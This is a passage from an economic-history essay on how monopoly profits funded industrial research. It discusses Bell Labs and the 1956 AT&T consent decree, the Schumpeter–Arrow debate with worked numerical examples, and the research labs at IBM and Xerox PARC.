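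The research department still had unusual freedom. Hannay told Physics Today that the size of each effort roughly matched its expected interest to the Bell System, but that "we're generous in our interpretation about what might be relevant". The laboratory had people working on astrophysics, psychology and economics. It did no experimental high-energy physics, though some of its theorists worked in that field. It employed 481 physicists with doctorates, about 2.5 percent of the national total. Its scientists could publish, and they did not have to teach or apply for grants.

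This freedom was rare. In 1981 only seven of 110 American companies doing research and development in information technology did any basic research. Yet the Bell System spent a smaller share of its revenue on research and development than IBM did, 3.3 percent compared with 6 percent in 1982, although the two companies spent similar amounts in dollars. The comparison is a little unfair, because most of AT&T's revenue came from running telephone service. As a share of manufacturing sales alone, the Bell System's spending was about 9.8 percent in the 1970s.

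Defence work also brought in money, in addition to what subscribers paid. It provided 30 percent of Bell Labs' income in 1971, but only about 2 percent by 1976. The published figures do not show how much of the earlier military money paid for research that AT&T would otherwise have had to fund itself or do without.

### The transistor and the needs of the network

Long telephone lines need amplifiers because a signal weakens as it travels. Bardeen's work on surface states was basic physics, but it grew out of a failed semiconductor amplifier, and AT&T already knew it could use a working one on its long lines.

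This was the practical advantage of attaching a research laboratory to a telephone network. The license fee also suited such work. Nobody knew whether explaining the failure would lead to a working amplifier, so a payment from Western Electric for a particular piece of equipment would have been harder to justify.

Many of the transistor's uses turned out to be outside AT&T. Late in 1951 Bell began selling other companies licences to make transistors for $25,000 each, and it invited the buyers to a symposium to learn the technology. According to PBS (1999), Mervin Kelly, the president of Bell Labs, had two reasons for sharing it. The government had already sued AT&T under the antitrust laws, and he wanted to show that the company shared its inventions. He also expected other laboratories to improve the transistor, so the spillover from Bell's research would eventually benefit AT&T, which had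 paid for it.

Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, later credited the antitrust suit with letting an independent semiconductor industry get started. The National Research Council credits the mandatory licensing of the transistor patent, but licences went on sale more than four years before a court required any. The lawsuit may still have prompted them, though AT&T also had some reason of its own to share the transistor.

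### What the 1956 consent decree required

In January 1949, the government sued AT&T and Western Electric, accusing them of monopolizing telephone equipment. It asked the court to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split it into three competing companies. The case ended seven years later in a consent decree that left the Bell System intact.

The decree had two main terms. The first required Bell to license its existing patents free of charge to any applicant except General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse, which already had an agreement to exchange patents with it. This covered 7,820 patents, or 1.3 percent of all unexpired American patents. Bell could charge a reasonable royalty for later patents. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, it also had to supply technical information along with its patents, for a reasonable fee. The second term confined the Bell System to telecommunications,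 so it could not sell products such as computers, even if its own scientists had invented the parts.

Neither of these accounts of the decree lists funding research as a condition for AT&T to keep its monopoly, though people often say it was one. The history does not fit such a condition either, since Bell Labs had been running for three decades by 1956 and AT&T's research and development spending stayed at 0.5 percent of revenue before and after the decree. A promise to do fundamental research did appear in the license contract that AT&T had written for its own local companies in 1918.

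The story has some basis, because research did help AT&T avoid a breakup. Bell Labs had worked on radar and encryption during the Second World War, and the Bell System later ran Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory. The Defense Department lobbied for AT&T, and the Attorney General invited the company to suggest concessions that would do it no real injury. In 1954 AT&T itself proposed compulsory licensing, although at reasonable royalties. The Secretary of Defense backed the company in a memorandum to the Attorney General, warning that separating Western Electric would be "contrary to the vital interests of our nation". By the time AT&T made its proposal, its share price had risen about 11 percent relative to other large companies, which suggests that investors thought keeping Western Electric was worth much more to AT&T than the patent rights it would give up.

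### The effects on other inventors

Compulsory licensing on this scale also let Watzinger and colleagues use patent citations to test how a dominant firm's patents affect other inventors. A new patent must cite the earlier patents it builds on, even when those are free to use, so a rise in citations suggests that more inventors were building on Bell's work.

The study compared 4,533 Bell patents published before 1949, when the lawsuit began, with 70,180 patents owned by others. It matched each Bell patent with patents from the same year and technical field that had received the same number of citations before 1949. The two groups then received similar numbers of citations until 1954. The Bell patents began to receive more citations than the others in 1955, after AT&T had proposed licensing but before the decree was final. The difference had disappeared by about 1960, when the average patent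 in the sample expired.

Between 1955 and 1960, other companies cited every 100 Bell patents about 13.5 times a year, 17 percent more than the estimated 11.5 without the decree. The published standard error implies a range of roughly 7 to 28 percent for the increase. If the effect was the same for all 7,820 patents, it amounts to some 940 extra citations over the period. The study values the resulting patents at up to $5.7 billion in recent dollars. This assumes that nobody would have made the inventions without free access to Bell's patents, so the true figure is probably much lower.

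The matching is only convincing if nothing else made Bell's technology more useful in 1955. The study therefore looked at General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse, and at ITT, which already shared patents with Bell. Free licensing gave these companies nothing new, and their citations to Bell patents did not rise. A general boom in electronics should have raised their citations too, so this is fairly good evidence that the licensing caused the increase elsewhere.

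Small newcomers gained the most. Citations by individual inventors and by young, small companies rose 32 percent, compared with about 6 percent for everyone else. Large companies could already offer Bell their own patents in exchange, while newcomers had to negotiate terms and then pay a royalty of 1 to 6 percent of their sales price.

In telecommunications equipment, the study found no increase, even though 42 percent of the patents were in that field. Anyone could now use Bell's telephone patents, but the main customers for telephone equipment were Bell's own operating companies, which bought from Western Electric. Other companies therefore had few buyers for a better telephone.

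If AT&T had funded research mainly to capture the benefits, free licensing and confinement to one industry should have reduced its spending. But the ratio of research and development to revenue did not fall, and Bell Labs grew from 10,000 people in 1955 to 12,000 in 1960. Its total number of patents was only slightly below the number expected from the growth of other companies. Bell did build less on its own patents, though. Its citations to them fell by 0.6 a year per 100 patents, which is described in the study as small beside the gain elsewhere but was almost a third of the expected number of about 1.9.

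The decree changed the direction of the research more than the amount. After 1956, a larger share of Bell's patents concerned communications, the only business the decree left open to it. This fits the view that the license fee determined how much research Bell could do, and that the prospect of using the results influenced which research it chose. The decree tested the second point only weakly, because Bell could still charge royalties on new patents at close to the old rates.

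### Slow deployment and the closed network

According to the National Research Council, the old Bell System faced little pressure to innovate in its services and adopted some of Bell Labs' inventions slowly or not at all. The Council also criticizes it for refusing to let customers attach other companies' equipment until the government forced it to.

In the 1950s the average AT&T product stayed in production for about 20 years, and the company often waited before introducing what Bell Labs had invented. In a reply to Riordan, the historian Orville Butler, who co-wrote a history of Western Electric, argues that this waiting helped pay for the research, because a monopoly, unlike a company with competitors, could wait for each product to earn an adequate return before replacing it with a better one.

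AT&T also had accounting and engineering reasons to be patient. It owned a huge network, built its equipment to last, and recovered the cost over 20 to 40 years. If a new switch made a ten-year-old one obsolete, subscribers still had to finish paying for the old one. Patience was reasonable for a telephone exchange, but the delay could be expensive for the public. At a discount rate of 5 percent, a benefit that arrives ten years late loses 39 percent of its present value. A full assessment of the monopoly's research would subtract such losses from the value of the inventions, but no source gives a total for either.

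The number of unused patents is weaker evidence of delay. A federal investigation in the 1930s found that Bell owned or controlled 9,255 patents and used only 4,225 of them. Some of the rest may have blocked competitors, but a laboratory doing basic research will produce inventions its owner has no use for.

AT&T defended the ban on outside equipment by arguing that the network had to work as one system. It said that a bad telephone or switch could spoil service for other people, and that only a company responsible for everything could guarantee quality. The FCC accepted this argument for many years. When the government sued again in 1974, AT&T's chairman, John deButts, also used it against a breakup. In Time's *A Most Peculiar Slap at Ma Bell*, he predicted that dividing responsibility for the network would make service worse and much more expensive.

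Bell Labs' executives thought their research depended on keeping the Bell System together. Hannay told Physics Today that a company with a smaller commitment to research could never have developed the No. 4 ESS switch, and that the British Post Office had needed help from five companies with a much smaller one. William Keefauver, who ran the patent department, said that researchers, manufacturers and telephone companies constantly discussed their problems with each other, and that after a breakup they would instead worry about leaks and confidential information. The executives were defending their employer in a lawsuit, and one reader, Howard Loehman, complained in a letter to the magazine that they had simply repeated the standard Bell position. He thought a careful reorganization might improve the laboratory.

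The argument is fairly strong for the switches and long-distance lines at the centre of the network, where one design has to work with all the others, but much weaker for the telephone on a customer's desk. In 1968 the FCC's Carterfone decision allowed customers to attach their own equipment, and in the 1970s the agency set up a registration programme for it. If registration was enough to protect the network, a complete ban on customers' equipment had never been necessary.

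Western Electric's loss of sales once it faced competition suggests how far it had fallen behind. It had supplied every private branch exchange (the switchboard used inside an office building) on Bell's network, but eight years after customers gained the right to buy their own, its share of American sales was 24 percent. The Office of Technology Assessment blames higher prices and slowness in bringing out new products, and reports that Western Electric's small digital exchanges cost about 75 percent more to make than those of its lowest-cost competitor. Regulation caused part of the delay, because AT&T needed approval for each new product and its competitors did not.

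## Schumpeter, Arrow and the theory of monopoly and innovation, 1942 to 1982

AT&T's monopoly paid for the work that led to the transistor, and it also let the company keep a product in production for about 20 years on average. Economists have a theory for each effect. Joseph Schumpeter, an Austrian economist at Harvard, argued in 1942 that firms need some protection from competition before they will invest in anything new. Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a protected firm gains less from an invention than a newcomer would, because the invention would partly replace profit the firm already earns. Schumpeter and Arrow were partly answering different questions, and only Arrow dealt directly with basic research. *Beyond Schumpeter vs. Arrow* (Baker 2007) describes how the later debate associates each man with one side of a single question.

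### Schumpeter's two arguments

Textbooks taught that a monopoly charges more and produces less than competing firms would. In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy*, first published in the United States in 1942, Schumpeter (1943) accepted this for an economy where products and methods stay the same. But he thought capitalism consists of "creative destruction", in which new products and methods keep destroying old ones. He argued that the competition that matters to a shopkeeper comes from department stores and supermarkets, not from similar shops.

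One of Schumpeter's arguments is about firms that already have market power. Long-term investment is risky in an economy that changes unpredictably, so firms look for protection. Some can get a patent or a long contract, and others charge high prices while they can. Schumpeter compared this to insurance. Nobody objects when a firm insures itself against war and adds the premium to its prices. A firm that can't buy insurance and charges more to build up a reserve is doing much the same thing, but an economist who looks only at that year's prices will see monopoly profit. High prices may also be the easiest way to raise money for investment. Other economists replied that borrowing would be more efficient. Schumpeter thought they were wrong about how capitalism works, though he didn't argue the point at length. He put more weight on stability than on cash, and thought the main value of being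 the only seller was protection from temporary disorder in the market and room for long-range planning.

His other argument is about market power that a firm hopes to win. Suppose a firm spends $10 million developing a product that competitors can copy on the day it goes on sale. The competitors have no development costs to recover, so they push the price down to the cost of production, and the firm never gets its $10 million back. Schumpeter concluded that perfectly free entry into a new field might stop anyone from entering it. A few innovators make far more than they needed to justify the investment, and he called these cases "the baits that lure capital on to untried trails". He thought they helped explain why so many people invest for so little return. In the prosperous 1920s, about half of American corporations made losses, no profit, or too little profit to have justified the effort.

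Current monopoly profits can fund research, and the profits expected from an innovation can motivate it, but one can change without the other. A fall in today's margins leaves a firm with less money for research without reducing the reward for its next innovation. Faster copying reduces that reward even if the firm is still rich. A start-up can pursue the reward without any market power.

Schumpeter's main example was the Aluminum Company of America. Between 1890 and 1929 the price of its aluminium fell by about 91 percent after adjusting for inflation, and its output rose from 30 to 103,400 metric tons, although its patent protection ended in 1909. So a dominant firm can keep improving for decades, but Schumpeter had no competitive aluminium industry to compare it with.

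Schumpeter's defense of monopoly had limits. He thought that cartels covering the whole economy might stop progress, and he agreed that some monopolists become complacent. He expected such complacency to be uncommon, because outside the public utilities a single seller could keep its position for decades only by not behaving like a monopolist. AT&T was a public utility whose customers could not leave, so it largely escaped the threat of competition that Schumpeter expected to keep big firms alert.

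Schumpeter had fairly practical research in mind, closer to the work of Bell Labs' engineers than to that of its astrophysicists. He wrote that a modern firm sets up a research department as soon as it feels it can afford one, and that everyone in it knows their living depends on devising improvements.

### Arrow's comparison

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, compared the value of an invention to a monopolist with its value to an inventor who licenses it to a competitive industry. An example with made-up numbers shows how the comparison works. Buyers take Q units of a product when the price in dollars is

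P = 100 − Q

Each unit costs $60 to make, and an invention would cut this to $50. All profits are totals over the life of the patent.

A monopolist with a unit cost of c earns (100 − Q − c) × Q, which is highest when Q = (100 − c)/2. At a cost of $60 it sells 20 units for $80 each and earns $400. At a cost of $50 it sells 25 units for $75 each and earns $625. The invention is worth the difference, $225.

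In a competitive industry, firms sell at cost, so the price is $60 and buyers take 40 units. An outside inventor patents the cheaper method and charges a royalty of just under $10 a unit. Firms accept because the new method, including the royalty, still costs slightly less than the old one. The inventor collects about $400, which matches the monopolist's original profit only by coincidence. If the invention costs $300 to develop, it is worth developing for the outside inventor but not for the monopolist.

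With the invention, the monopolist would earn $625 and the inventor would earn $400. But the monopolist already earns $400, so it would gain only $225, while the inventor, who starts from nothing, would gain the full $400. Gilbert (2006), in the survey *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, credits the economist Jean Tirole with naming the monopolist's weaker incentive the "replacement effect."

The size of the invention matters too:

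| Unit cost after the invention | Worth to the monopolist | Worth to the outside inventor | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $59 | $20 | $40 | $20 | 2.0 |
| $50 | $225 | $400 | $175 | 1.8 |
| $10 | $1,625 | $2,025 | $400 | 1.25 |

A tiny cost saving is worth about twice as much in the competitive industry because that industry sells twice as many units. If an invention cuts the cost from $60 to $10, the most profitable price is $55. Producers using the old method can't compete at that price, and economists call such an invention drastic. An inventor in the competitive industry then earns as much as a monopolist with the new method would, but the monopolist's incentive to invent is smaller by exactly the $400 it was already earning. As Arrow showed, the difference between the two incentives grows with the size of the invention while their ratio shrinks, so a monopolist has proportionally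 less reason to neglect a large invention than a small one.

Arrow argued that even competition produces too little invention. If everyone could use the $50 method for free, the price would fall to $50 and society would gain $450. A project costing $425 would therefore be worth doing, but neither the monopolist nor the outside inventor would do it.

Arrow also defined monopoly strictly, as a market in which only the monopolist can invent and no new firm can enter. He classed a temporary monopoly as closer to competition if it rested on an earlier innovation and newcomers could challenge it. Many of Schumpeter's big firms would count as competitive by this test, so Arrow's result is a weak argument against them.

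Arrow's result is weaker for new products. According to Gilbert, a monopolist that adds a better product can keep selling the old one to customers who won't pay for the new one, and may earn more from both than a newcomer could from the new product alone. Arrow's result is more likely to hold when the new product makes the old one obsolete.

### When a rival could get the invention first

In Arrow's model, a monopolist can reject an invention and carry on as before. In 1982 the economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery asked what happens if someone else can then adopt it.

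Suppose the monopolist and an entrant bid for the patent on the $50 method. If the entrant wins, it charges just under $60, which the monopolist can't match without a loss. The entrant sells 40 units and earns about $400, so it would bid up to that amount. The monopolist earns $625 if it wins and nothing if it loses, so it would bid up to $625 for an invention that was worth only $225 to it in Arrow's case.

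The ranking reverses because the monopolist can no longer keep its old profit by doing nothing. It can also outbid the entrant, because a single seller with the new method charges $75, while competition between the two firms would hold the price to about $60. The monopolist outbids the entrant even if losing would leave it some profit. If each firm chooses how much to produce and lets the price adjust, an entrant with the new method still earns $400 and the monopolist keeps $100. The monopolist would then bid up to $525, more than the entrant's $400.

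A simple formula connects the two results. (It is an illustration, and neither article uses it.) Let q be the chance that a rival gets the invention if the monopolist does not. With the first set of numbers, the invention is worth

625 − (1 − q) × 400 = 225 + 400q

to the monopolist. Arrow's case is q = 0 and Gilbert and Newbery's is q = 1. The monopolist's incentive overtakes the entrant's $400 once q rises above about 44 percent. On this reasoning a monopolist has the least reason to invent when it is safest, although Schumpeter valued safety for the long-range planning it allows. Both can be true if safety helps a firm finish long projects but gives it less reason to start the ones that would replace its own product.

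Cozzi (2007), in *The Arrow Effect under Competitive R&D*, reaches a similar conclusion for an economy where anyone can do research on equal terms. Other firms will make the monopolist's product obsolete at the same rate however much the monopolist spends on research, so its existing profit gives it no reason to spend less.

A monopolist may even buy a patent that it has no use for. Suppose a second production method also costs $60 a unit. It would add nothing to the monopolist's profit, but an entrant could use it to start a competing business. If the two firms then each chose how much to produce, each would earn about $178. The monopolist would pay up to $222 for the patent to keep its $400 profit, while the entrant would pay only up to $178. Norbäck and colleagues (2020) call these "sleeping patents" and trace the idea to Gilbert and Newbery.

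Gilbert's survey lists the assumptions behind the 1982 result:

- The firm that bids the most is almost certain to get the patent.
- No other route into the market exists.
- The monopolist has no competitors in the old technology.
- The entrant can't sell the patent to the monopolist afterwards.

The survey links the resale assumption to the economist Stephen Salant, who had responded to the article at once in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"* (1982). In the example, an entrant that wins the patent can earn $400 by competing. If it sells the patent to the monopolist instead, the two firms have $625 to share. If they split the extra $225 equally, the patent is worth $512.50 to the entrant. The monopolist gets $112.50 even if it loses the bidding, so winning is also worth $512.50 to it. However they split the extra, both firms value the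 patent equally, so the monopolist loses its advantage.

The outcome also depends on how certain research is to succeed. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* notes that when research involves no luck, an arbitrarily small lead is enough to keep a rival out. Jennifer Reinganum's 1983 model added luck, so that spending more makes a discovery more likely at any given moment without guaranteeing one. The monopolist earns its old profit until somebody succeeds, which gives it a reason not to hurry, so it spends less than the entrant on a drastic invention. Replying to Gilbert and Newbery in *Uncertain innovation and the persistence of monopoly* (1984), Reinganum concluded that the incumbent would patent the innovation "less often than not". Gilbert adds in his survey that the ranking can reverse again when the old technology remains a close substitute for the new, and that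 in plausible numerical examples the monopolist spends more than twice as much as the entrant. With so many conditions attached, the theory doesn't establish whether monopoly generally helps or hurts invention, but it does identify which facts about an industry matter.

### Managers who do not maximize profit

All of these firms calculate carefully and choose whatever is most profitable. The English economist John Hicks had doubted that monopolists do this, writing in a 1935 survey of monopoly theory that "the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life". If the $50 method costs $200 to develop, Arrow's monopolist develops it and gains $25, but Hicks's may decide that $25 isn't worth the trouble of reorganizing its factories. A firm with close competitors has less choice, because rivals that cut their costs can take its customers.

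A monopolist can have good reason to avoid new methods even if its managers aren't lazy. These often interrupt production for a while, and Thomas Holmes, David Levine and James Schmitz point out that the lost sales cost more when the price is further above cost. If a monopolist makes $20 on each unit and the change costs it five sales, it loses $100, while a competitive firm selling at cost loses nothing.

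A monopolist's quiet life might still be good for long-horizon research, since managers who aren't trying to maximize profit may leave the scientists alone. Richard Cyert and James March developed a theory along these lines in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). They described a firm as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders and others who want different things. They defined organizational slack as what the firm has left after giving each group just enough to keep it in the coalition. Slack grows in good years, and in bad years the firm can cut it without losing any of these groups.

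Slack pays for projects that have strong supporters inside the firm but that it would reject if money were tight. Suppose a company earns $400 million and its shareholders are content with $350 million. A research director might get $20 million of the $50 million in slack for physics without having to show what it will return. If profit falls to $360 million, only $10 million of slack remains and the physicists have to compete for it with everyone else. The same would happen if profit stayed at $400 million but the shareholders began to demand $390 million.

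Cyert and March also expected firms to search for new ideas when results fall below target, but to look close to the problem for something that works soon. A fall in profit could therefore shift research spending from long-term work to quick fixes without changing the total. But firms can also spend slack on things other than research, such as larger offices.

### Research with no known payoff

Every dollar figure in the bidding example depends on knowing that the invention will cut the cost from $60 to $50. Nobody could have made a comparable estimate for Bardeen's study of surface states when it began, so the firms in these models face a much easier decision than AT&T did.

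The model of a contest over a patent applies least well to early research, because it assumes a single prize that the winner can own, and early research seldom offers one. The replacement effect applies, but later. When a study begins, nobody can tell whether its results will displace the firm's own product, so existing profits give the firm little reason to refuse it. The effect grows as a use for the results becomes clear, so a monopolist might willingly fund the science and then hesitate to develop the product.

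Appropriability favours the monopolist. Arrow called it the only ground for thinking that monopoly could give a stronger incentive, and he left it out of his calculation. In the example, the invention is worth $400 to the outside inventor only if the inventor collects royalties from the whole industry. If firms copy the method and the inventor collects less than about 56 percent of those royalties, the invention is worth less than the $225 it is worth to the monopolist, which can use the method itself. This may well be the usual case for basic findings, because they are hard to license. Like Nelson, Arrow saw them mainly as an input to other people's work, and he thought such research "especially unlikely to be rewarded".

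Arrow's discussion of risk applies most directly to corporate research. A firm can't insure a research project, because an insurer can't tell bad luck from poor work and the insured researchers would have less reason to succeed. A big company can instead insure itself by running many projects. Suppose each project costs $1 million and has a one in ten chance of returning $15 million. A firm that can afford only one will lose its money nine times out of ten. A firm that runs 50 independent projects will lose money overall only about one time in four. This advantage comes from size, so a large firm in a competitive industry has it too.

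Selling the results is difficult for a related reason. Buyers can't judge what information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they have it without paying. Investors assessing an unfinished project face a similar difficulty, which gives some support to Schumpeter's view that firms need money of their own.

Arrow recommended that the government, or some other body that doesn't have to make a profit, pay for more basic research, rather than leaving the problem to monopolies or competitive firms. He observed that universities, governments and private individuals had done most of this research. He also doubted that research had to be organized around firms, since a researcher's talent probably mattered more than the company they worked for.

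## IBM and Xerox: research funded by dominance without rate regulation

IBM and Xerox both dominated their markets, but no commission set their prices or approved their research as a cost. If either company cut $10 million from its research budget, its pre-tax profit rose by $10 million. AT&T, whose rates were regulated, would eventually have had to pass the saving on to its subscribers. The laboratories at IBM and Xerox therefore depended on managers who believed in research, or who had so much money that they didn't look closely at research spending.

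### IBM's research division

IBM opened its first full research laboratory in 1945, in a former fraternity house near Columbia University. MIT Technology Review's *Into the Big Blue Yonder* describes the opening as an act of vengeance. IBM had helped Howard Aiken, a Harvard graduate student, build the Mark I, a giant electromechanical computer. Aiken's press release ignored IBM's role, so Thomas Watson, the company's head, wanted a better machine.

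The laboratory grew into a division when electronics replaced electromechanical equipment and IBM suddenly needed scientists. According to a recollection on Web of Stories, Thomas Watson Jr. first picked the dean of an engineering school to run it. Someone warned Watson that the dean would fail because he had not worked at Los Alamos, at MIT's radar laboratory or in Washington during the war. IBM instead chose Emanuel Piore, who was well connected in government science. The American Institute of Physics' *IBM Research* dates his time there from 1956, when IBM also opened a laboratory in Zurich.

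IBM could easily afford this. In 1972 it earned $1.27 billion on revenue of $9.53 billion, or about 13 cents on the dollar, according to its own chronology. By 1982 it was spending 6 percent of revenue on research and development, most of it to develop products. In the early 1990s the research division cost roughly $550 million a year, or 11 percent of IBM's $5.1 billion in research and development spending. If the proportion was similar in 1982, the division took about 0.65 percent of IBM's revenue, compared with about 0.25 percent of the Bell System's revenue for research in the narrow sense. The comparison is rough, because IBM's division also did a good deal of applied work.

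IBM's research division still got most of its money from corporate headquarters in 2001, but MIT Technology Review's *Old Dogs Can Learn New Tricks* (2001) reports that a growing share came from the business units, which made researchers pay more attention to those units' needs. In earlier decades the product divisions had little financial control over the laboratories. The research division's motto was "famous for its science and technology and vital to IBM", and the physicist Wolf-Ekkehard Blanz, who had worked at IBM's San Jose laboratory, recalled that it was perfectly acceptable to excel at only one of the two.

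Central funding protected long-term projects from managers who had products to ship. But because those managers had not paid for the research, they lost nothing by ignoring its results. IBM later tried to fix this with joint programmes between research and the product laboratories, which the Computing Research Association describes as a way of getting inventions to market faster.

### A database and a microscope

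In 1970 Edgar Codd, a researcher at IBM's San Jose laboratory, proposed storing all the data in a database in plain tables. In the systems then on sale, including IBM's IMS, a programmer usually had to know how the records were linked and write instructions for following the links. Under Codd's proposal, a user would describe the result they wanted, such as every customer in Ohio who had bought a certain part, and the system would find it by matching customer numbers in a table of addresses and a table of orders.

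IBM researchers built a prototype relational database in the 1970s, along with the query language SQL, and published their work. A small company later named Oracle built its own system from the published papers and began selling it in 1979, two years before IBM sold one. MIT Technology Review attributes such delays partly to the business side, where success with established technology made radical approaches hard to accept. Arrow's replacement effect probably contributed, since IBM earned good money from its existing database, IMS, and Oracle had no older database to protect. IBM lost several years and gained a strong competitor, but it still captured some of the invention's value by eventually building a large relational database business.

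The scanning tunnelling microscope had much less to do with IBM's products. Gerd Binnig and Heinrich Rohrer built it at the Zurich laboratory in 1981. It holds a very sharp metal tip so close to a surface that electrons cross the gap, which would be impossible under classical physics. The current changes roughly tenfold when the gap changes by a tenth of a nanometre, less than the width of an atom. The microscope maps individual atoms by moving the tip back and forth and recording the current. Binnig and Rohrer shared the 1986 Nobel Prize in Physics.

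A chipmaker has some reason to study surfaces, but most of the microscope's users worked in other fields. Disruptor League's *Inside Four Decades of Breakthroughs at IBM Research* lists electrochemistry, molecular biology and nanotechnology among them. Better management could have brought IBM's relational database to market sooner, but it could hardly have collected payment from every field that learned something from the microscope. This is the kind of spillover Nelson had in mind. IBM was one of the broadest technology companies in the world, yet it was still too narrow to use most of the resulting knowledge.

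Other research did reach IBM's customers, including the first magnetic hard disk drive. But by the end of the 1980s, the division had a reputation as a "country club" whose researchers cared little about getting their ideas to market.

### The copier that nobody wanted

IBM could also have had a part in the plain-paper copier. According to *Antitrust and (Foreign) Innovation* (Mamrak, 2023), Chester Carlson, the inventor of xerography, approached more than a dozen large companies and none was interested. Battelle, a non-profit research institute, began supporting the work in 1944. Two years later Haloid, a small maker of photographic equipment in Rochester, New York, agreed to turn it into a product. Haloid later renamed itself Xerox.

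By the late 1950s Haloid had designed an office copier, the Model 914, and was looking for a partner to market it. Kodak, General Electric and IBM all declined. *The role of the business model in capturing value from innovation* (Chesbrough and Rosenbloom, 2002) explains why refusing was reasonable. A typical office copier sold for $300 and made 15 to 20 copies a day, while the 914 would cost about $2,000 to manufacture. IBM's consultants assumed that customers would have to buy the machine outright, and concluded that it had no future in offices.

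Haloid leased the 914 instead, for $95 a month. The price included service and 2,000 copies, and each further copy cost 4 cents. Customers turned out to make about 2,000 copies a day. With 20 working days, that is 40,000 copies a month, and the bill comes to

$95 + (38,000 × $0.04) = $1,615

Xerox's lease payments covered a copier's manufacturing cost in less than two months, not counting the cost of service and sales staff. The company's revenue grew from $30 million to $2.5 billion by 1972, when it had about 95 percent of the American market for plain-paper copiers.

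During the 1950s, Haloid spent more on developing the 914 than it earned in total. A small firm without monopoly profits paid for the research that created the monopoly, while much richer companies turned the technology down. This fits Schumpeter's argument that firms innovate for the profits they hope to win, and it counts against the idea that long-horizon research needs an already dominant firm.

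How much surplus Xerox earned afterwards depends on the measure. ITIF's *US Antitrust as an Anti-Competitiveness Weapon* (2025) calls its profits modest, because its 1968 margin of 11.1 percent was slightly below the American corporate average of 11.5 percent. Mamrak cites a finding by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that Xerox was the 17th most profitable American company by return on shareholders' equity. Even apart from the difference in dates, both can be right, because a profit of $11 on sales of $100 is an 11 percent margin but a 22 percent return if the owners have invested only $50. Return on the owners' money is the better guide to economic profit.

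### The Palo Alto Research Center

Growth in copier revenue began to slow at the end of the 1960s. Peter McColough, who became chief executive in 1968, wanted Xerox to supply "the architecture of information", and in 1969 Xerox bought a computer maker, Scientific Data Systems, for about a billion dollars. The next year it set up the Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in California to lead in technology. Copier profits let Xerox afford PARC, but McColough wanted it because copiers alone would not keep the company growing.

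The computer company soon collapsed, and Xerox closed it in 1975. PARC far exceeded expectations. During the 1970s its researchers had generous budgets and few limits on their research. They built personal computers with graphical screens, connected them through a network called Ethernet, and wrote software that foreshadowed Microsoft Word.

The U.S. government, not Xerox, had paid for some of the work behind these inventions. Robert Taylor, who recruited much of PARC's computer science laboratory, had run the computing office of the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) and knew the university groups that ARPA supported. Butler Lampson and Charles Thacker had worked on an ARPA project at Berkeley, and Alan Kay had studied in an ARPA-funded group at the University of Utah. Bill English came from Douglas Engelbart's laboratory at the Stanford Research Institute, where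 the government had funded work on the computer mouse. Robert Metcalfe based Ethernet partly on an ARPA-funded radio network at the University of Hawaii.

Nelson had argued that an invention costs less when more of the science already exists. In PARC's case, public money had paid for much of the science and for training the researchers. A company with the same copier profits in 1950 could not have built a lab like PARC, because there was hardly anyone to hire.

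### The laser printer and the personal computer

A copier of that period shone light on a page and focused the reflection on an electrically charged drum, which picked up toner and transferred it to paper. Gary Starkweather, a Xerox engineer who moved to PARC in 1971, used a laser to draw the image on the drum instead, so that a computer could print a page without a paper original. Xerox brought out a high-speed laser printer in 1977. It used much of the company's existing technology and suited customers who printed in large volumes and paid by the page. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom describe the result as a large and profitable new business.

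Xerox was slower with the personal computer. PARC had a working machine, the Alto, in 1973, but resistance from corporate executives delayed products based on it. In 1981 Xerox introduced the Star workstation, which it sold mainly to very large companies through its own sales force. One Star cost $16,995, and a system for three users cost more than $100,000, about half of it for the network and shared printer. Customers could not add equipment or software from other companies.

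IBM launched its much cheaper PC the same year and let other companies write programs and make parts for it. Apple, whose engineers had visited PARC in 1979, released the Macintosh in 1984. Xerox had the technology years earlier and plenty of money to develop it. But it sold the Star much as it sold copiers, which did not suit a product whose value would come largely from other companies' software.

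### Thirty-five companies that left Xerox

Some PARC researchers thought Xerox was moving too slowly and left to start their own companies. Henry Chesbrough, a business scholar, tried to trace every new company that took technology out of Xerox's research centres, including those other than PARC, between 1979 and 1998, and found 35. He counted a company only if it was a new legal entity, Xerox had worked on the technology for at least a year, and at least one Xerox researcher had left with it.

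Chesbrough and Rosenbloom looked closely at six of them:

| Company | Technology | How it did business | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3Com | Ethernet | Sold cards for IBM PCs through independent dealers | Worth about $17 billion in June 2000 |
| Adobe | Software for describing printed pages | Licensed it to makers of computers and printers | Worth more than $15 billion in June 2000 |
| SynOptics | Faster networks | Used wiring that customers already had | Succeeded |
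| Documentum | Document management | Worked with customers' existing equipment | Worth $323 million after its first day of trading in 1996 |
| Metaphor | Database queries for office staff | Sold complete systems through its own sales force | Sold to IBM for less than investors had put in |
| LiveWorks | Electronic whiteboards | Sold complete systems | Closed in 1997 after losing tens of millions |

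Chesbrough and Rosenbloom explain the difference by the business model, meaning how a company creates something customers value and gets paid for it. The four successful companies worked with other firms' products, while the two failures sold complete systems, as Xerox did. Adobe's founders had also planned to sell complete systems, until Steve Jobs of Apple told them he only wanted the software. When the founders were still at Xerox, the head of its printing division had refused to make an earlier version of the software an open standard, because he couldn't see how Xerox would make money by giving it away. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom think he may have been right about Xerox.

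Mike Lubell of the American Physical Society told Physics Today that the great industrial laboratories flourished partly because they did their research in-house from beginning to end. Xerox also kept manufacturing, sales and service in-house, and made its own paper. This approach helped Xerox sell the laser printer, but it also led the company to sell its Star workstation as a closed system.

The business-model explanation is plausible, but six cases can't test it. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom chose them to show a variety of approaches and knew how each had turned out. *The governance and performance of Xerox's technology spin-off companies* (2003) offers some support from the wider group of spin-offs. Companies with more venture capitalists on the board did better financially, and those with a Xerox insider as chief executive did worse. However, venture capitalists may have picked the better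 companies.

Comparing market values can also mislead. In June 2000, 3Com and Adobe were together worth about two and a half times as much as Xerox, which was worth roughly $13 billion. But the boom in technology shares was then near its height, Xerox's shares had already fallen steeply, and 3Com still owned most of Palm, a maker of pocket organizers that had nothing to do with PARC.

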